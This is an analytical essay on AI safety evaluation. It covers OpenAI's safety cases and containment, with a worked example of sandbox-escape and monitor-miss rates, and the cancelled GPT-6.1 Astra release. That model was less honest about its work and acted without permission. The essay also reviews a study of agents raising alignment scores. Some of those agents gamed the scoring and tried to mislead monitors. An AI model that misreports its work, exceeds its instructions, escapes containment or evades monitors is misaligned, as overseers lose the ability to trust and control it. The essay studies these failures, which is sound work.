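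In September 2026, after its agents had escaped their restrictions more than once, OpenAI set out its own vision of a safety case for training new models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he didn't know whether it would be enough, but that carrying it out in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

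In the November text, OpenAI says that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so during training it relies more on containment. Its most advanced models train without live internet access, and other models continually try to break out of the containment. Alignment matters more later, when the model has wider access. The same result on an alignment test could therefore be good enough for a sealed research system but not for a public product. Unlike a leaderboard score, a safety argument can take that difference in access into account.

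A company also has to explain how the parts of its safety argument fit together. Suppose a model tries to reach outside systems in 1% of training runs, a monitor misses 10% of attempts, and the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the model runs) fails to stop 5% of them. Multiplying these rates gives one escape in 20,000 runs, but that is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A model clever enough to get through the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses 80% of the attempts that beat the sandbox, there is one escape in 2,500 runs, eight times as many. A table of the three percentages would look the same in both cases, so the company should state which case it is assuming and why, so that reviewers can challenge the assumption.

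A safety case can persuade people because it is well written, much as confident speakers once persuaded DARPA's managers. Scores were meant to prevent this. The company that writes a safety case usually knows far more than its readers, and customers can't easily rank two safety cases. So it matters a great deal who reviews the argument and what they can see. METR had access to unpublished passages of Anthropic's risk report, and this kind of access makes review worthwhile. At OpenAI, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

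### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, that the new model had regressed by being less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and by pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from its pause in training some of its most capable models.

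This is good evidence that behavioural tests can change a company's decision. It also suggests that a bad result is more informative than a good one. A model that deceives users in a test can deceive users and sometimes does, whereas a model that never deceives anyone in a test may be honest or may have recognised the test. Hubinger's objection applies to good results, and he would probably not object to a company acting on bad ones.

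The case is weaker evidence that tests constrain a company when its interests favour release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. Skipping one version also mattered relatively little when new ones were coming out so often, although Mowshowitz thought it left Anthropic with a clear lead. OpenAI also compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so a similar result might have passed if Astra had been worse.

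OpenAI hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model. If the next version scores better, METR's doubt about better-behaved successors to GPT-5.6 Sol will apply to it too. The standard of explaining every failure would require OpenAI to first explain why GPT-6.1 Astra had become more deceptive.

### Machines that raise alignment scores

Alignment researchers can also treat safety scores as targets, and in August 2026 a group in Anthropic's fellowship programme had AI agents do so. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) covers ten problems, including deception, social bias and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent repeatedly read earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about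 30 minutes on one chip, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. This is a very pure form of SOTA-chasing, with a shared leaderboard and roughly 150 scored attempts per problem.

The researchers measured progress on each benchmark $b$ as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

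A model that goes from 40% to 85% has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, a share of 0.75. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

Most of the paper concerns ways in which the scores might mislead, and the researchers checked for several of them:

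| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The methods suit only the benchmarks that the agents were raising | A further benchmark that the agents never heard about | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten problems |
| The model has learned a test format | Petri, a tool that invents new scenarios and holds conversations of up to five turns | Better than the untrained model in almost every comparison |
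| The methods work only on small models | The same training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gains remained |
| The model is safer because it is less able | Tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following | No collapse, but some losses |
| The agents cheated | Monitors that read the code before training and the agents' records afterwards | 39 of 1,601 methods flagged |

The checks are better than those in most work where researchers chased scores by hand. When the agents raised the score on a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, which fits Goodhart's law and supports using several benchmarks at once. Methods that did better on the target benchmarks also tended to do better on Petri.

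The capability check is the weakest. It rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% interval lies entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a model can lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these falls could be noise, but noise alone would have produced some rises too. Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for general readers, describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong.

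The comparison with people also needs care. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Letting people iterate too would be fairer, but they cost $150 an hour, against about $4 for an agent, and few budgets would cover 150 human attempts.

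The agents also picked up some of the field's habits. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from the best-known paper on the subject. Of the 39 flagged methods, 26 reran the same training in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and one of these reruns was the only flagged method to reach the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues count this as cheating, though machine learning researchers have often reported the best of several runs without anyone calling it that. Ten other attempts copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and some tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

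In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result was a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was now trying to raise the Petri score, which had been the independent test in the main experiments, so the 65% has no comparable outside check. The researchers did reject any method that increased evaluation awareness. Without that rule, Sonnet 5 could have raised the score by making the model better at recognising Petri.

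Agents like these can work only on problems that someone already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. They add that harder failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days. A 30-minute training run and a set of fixed questions would miss them, and checking each attempted fix would take far longer.
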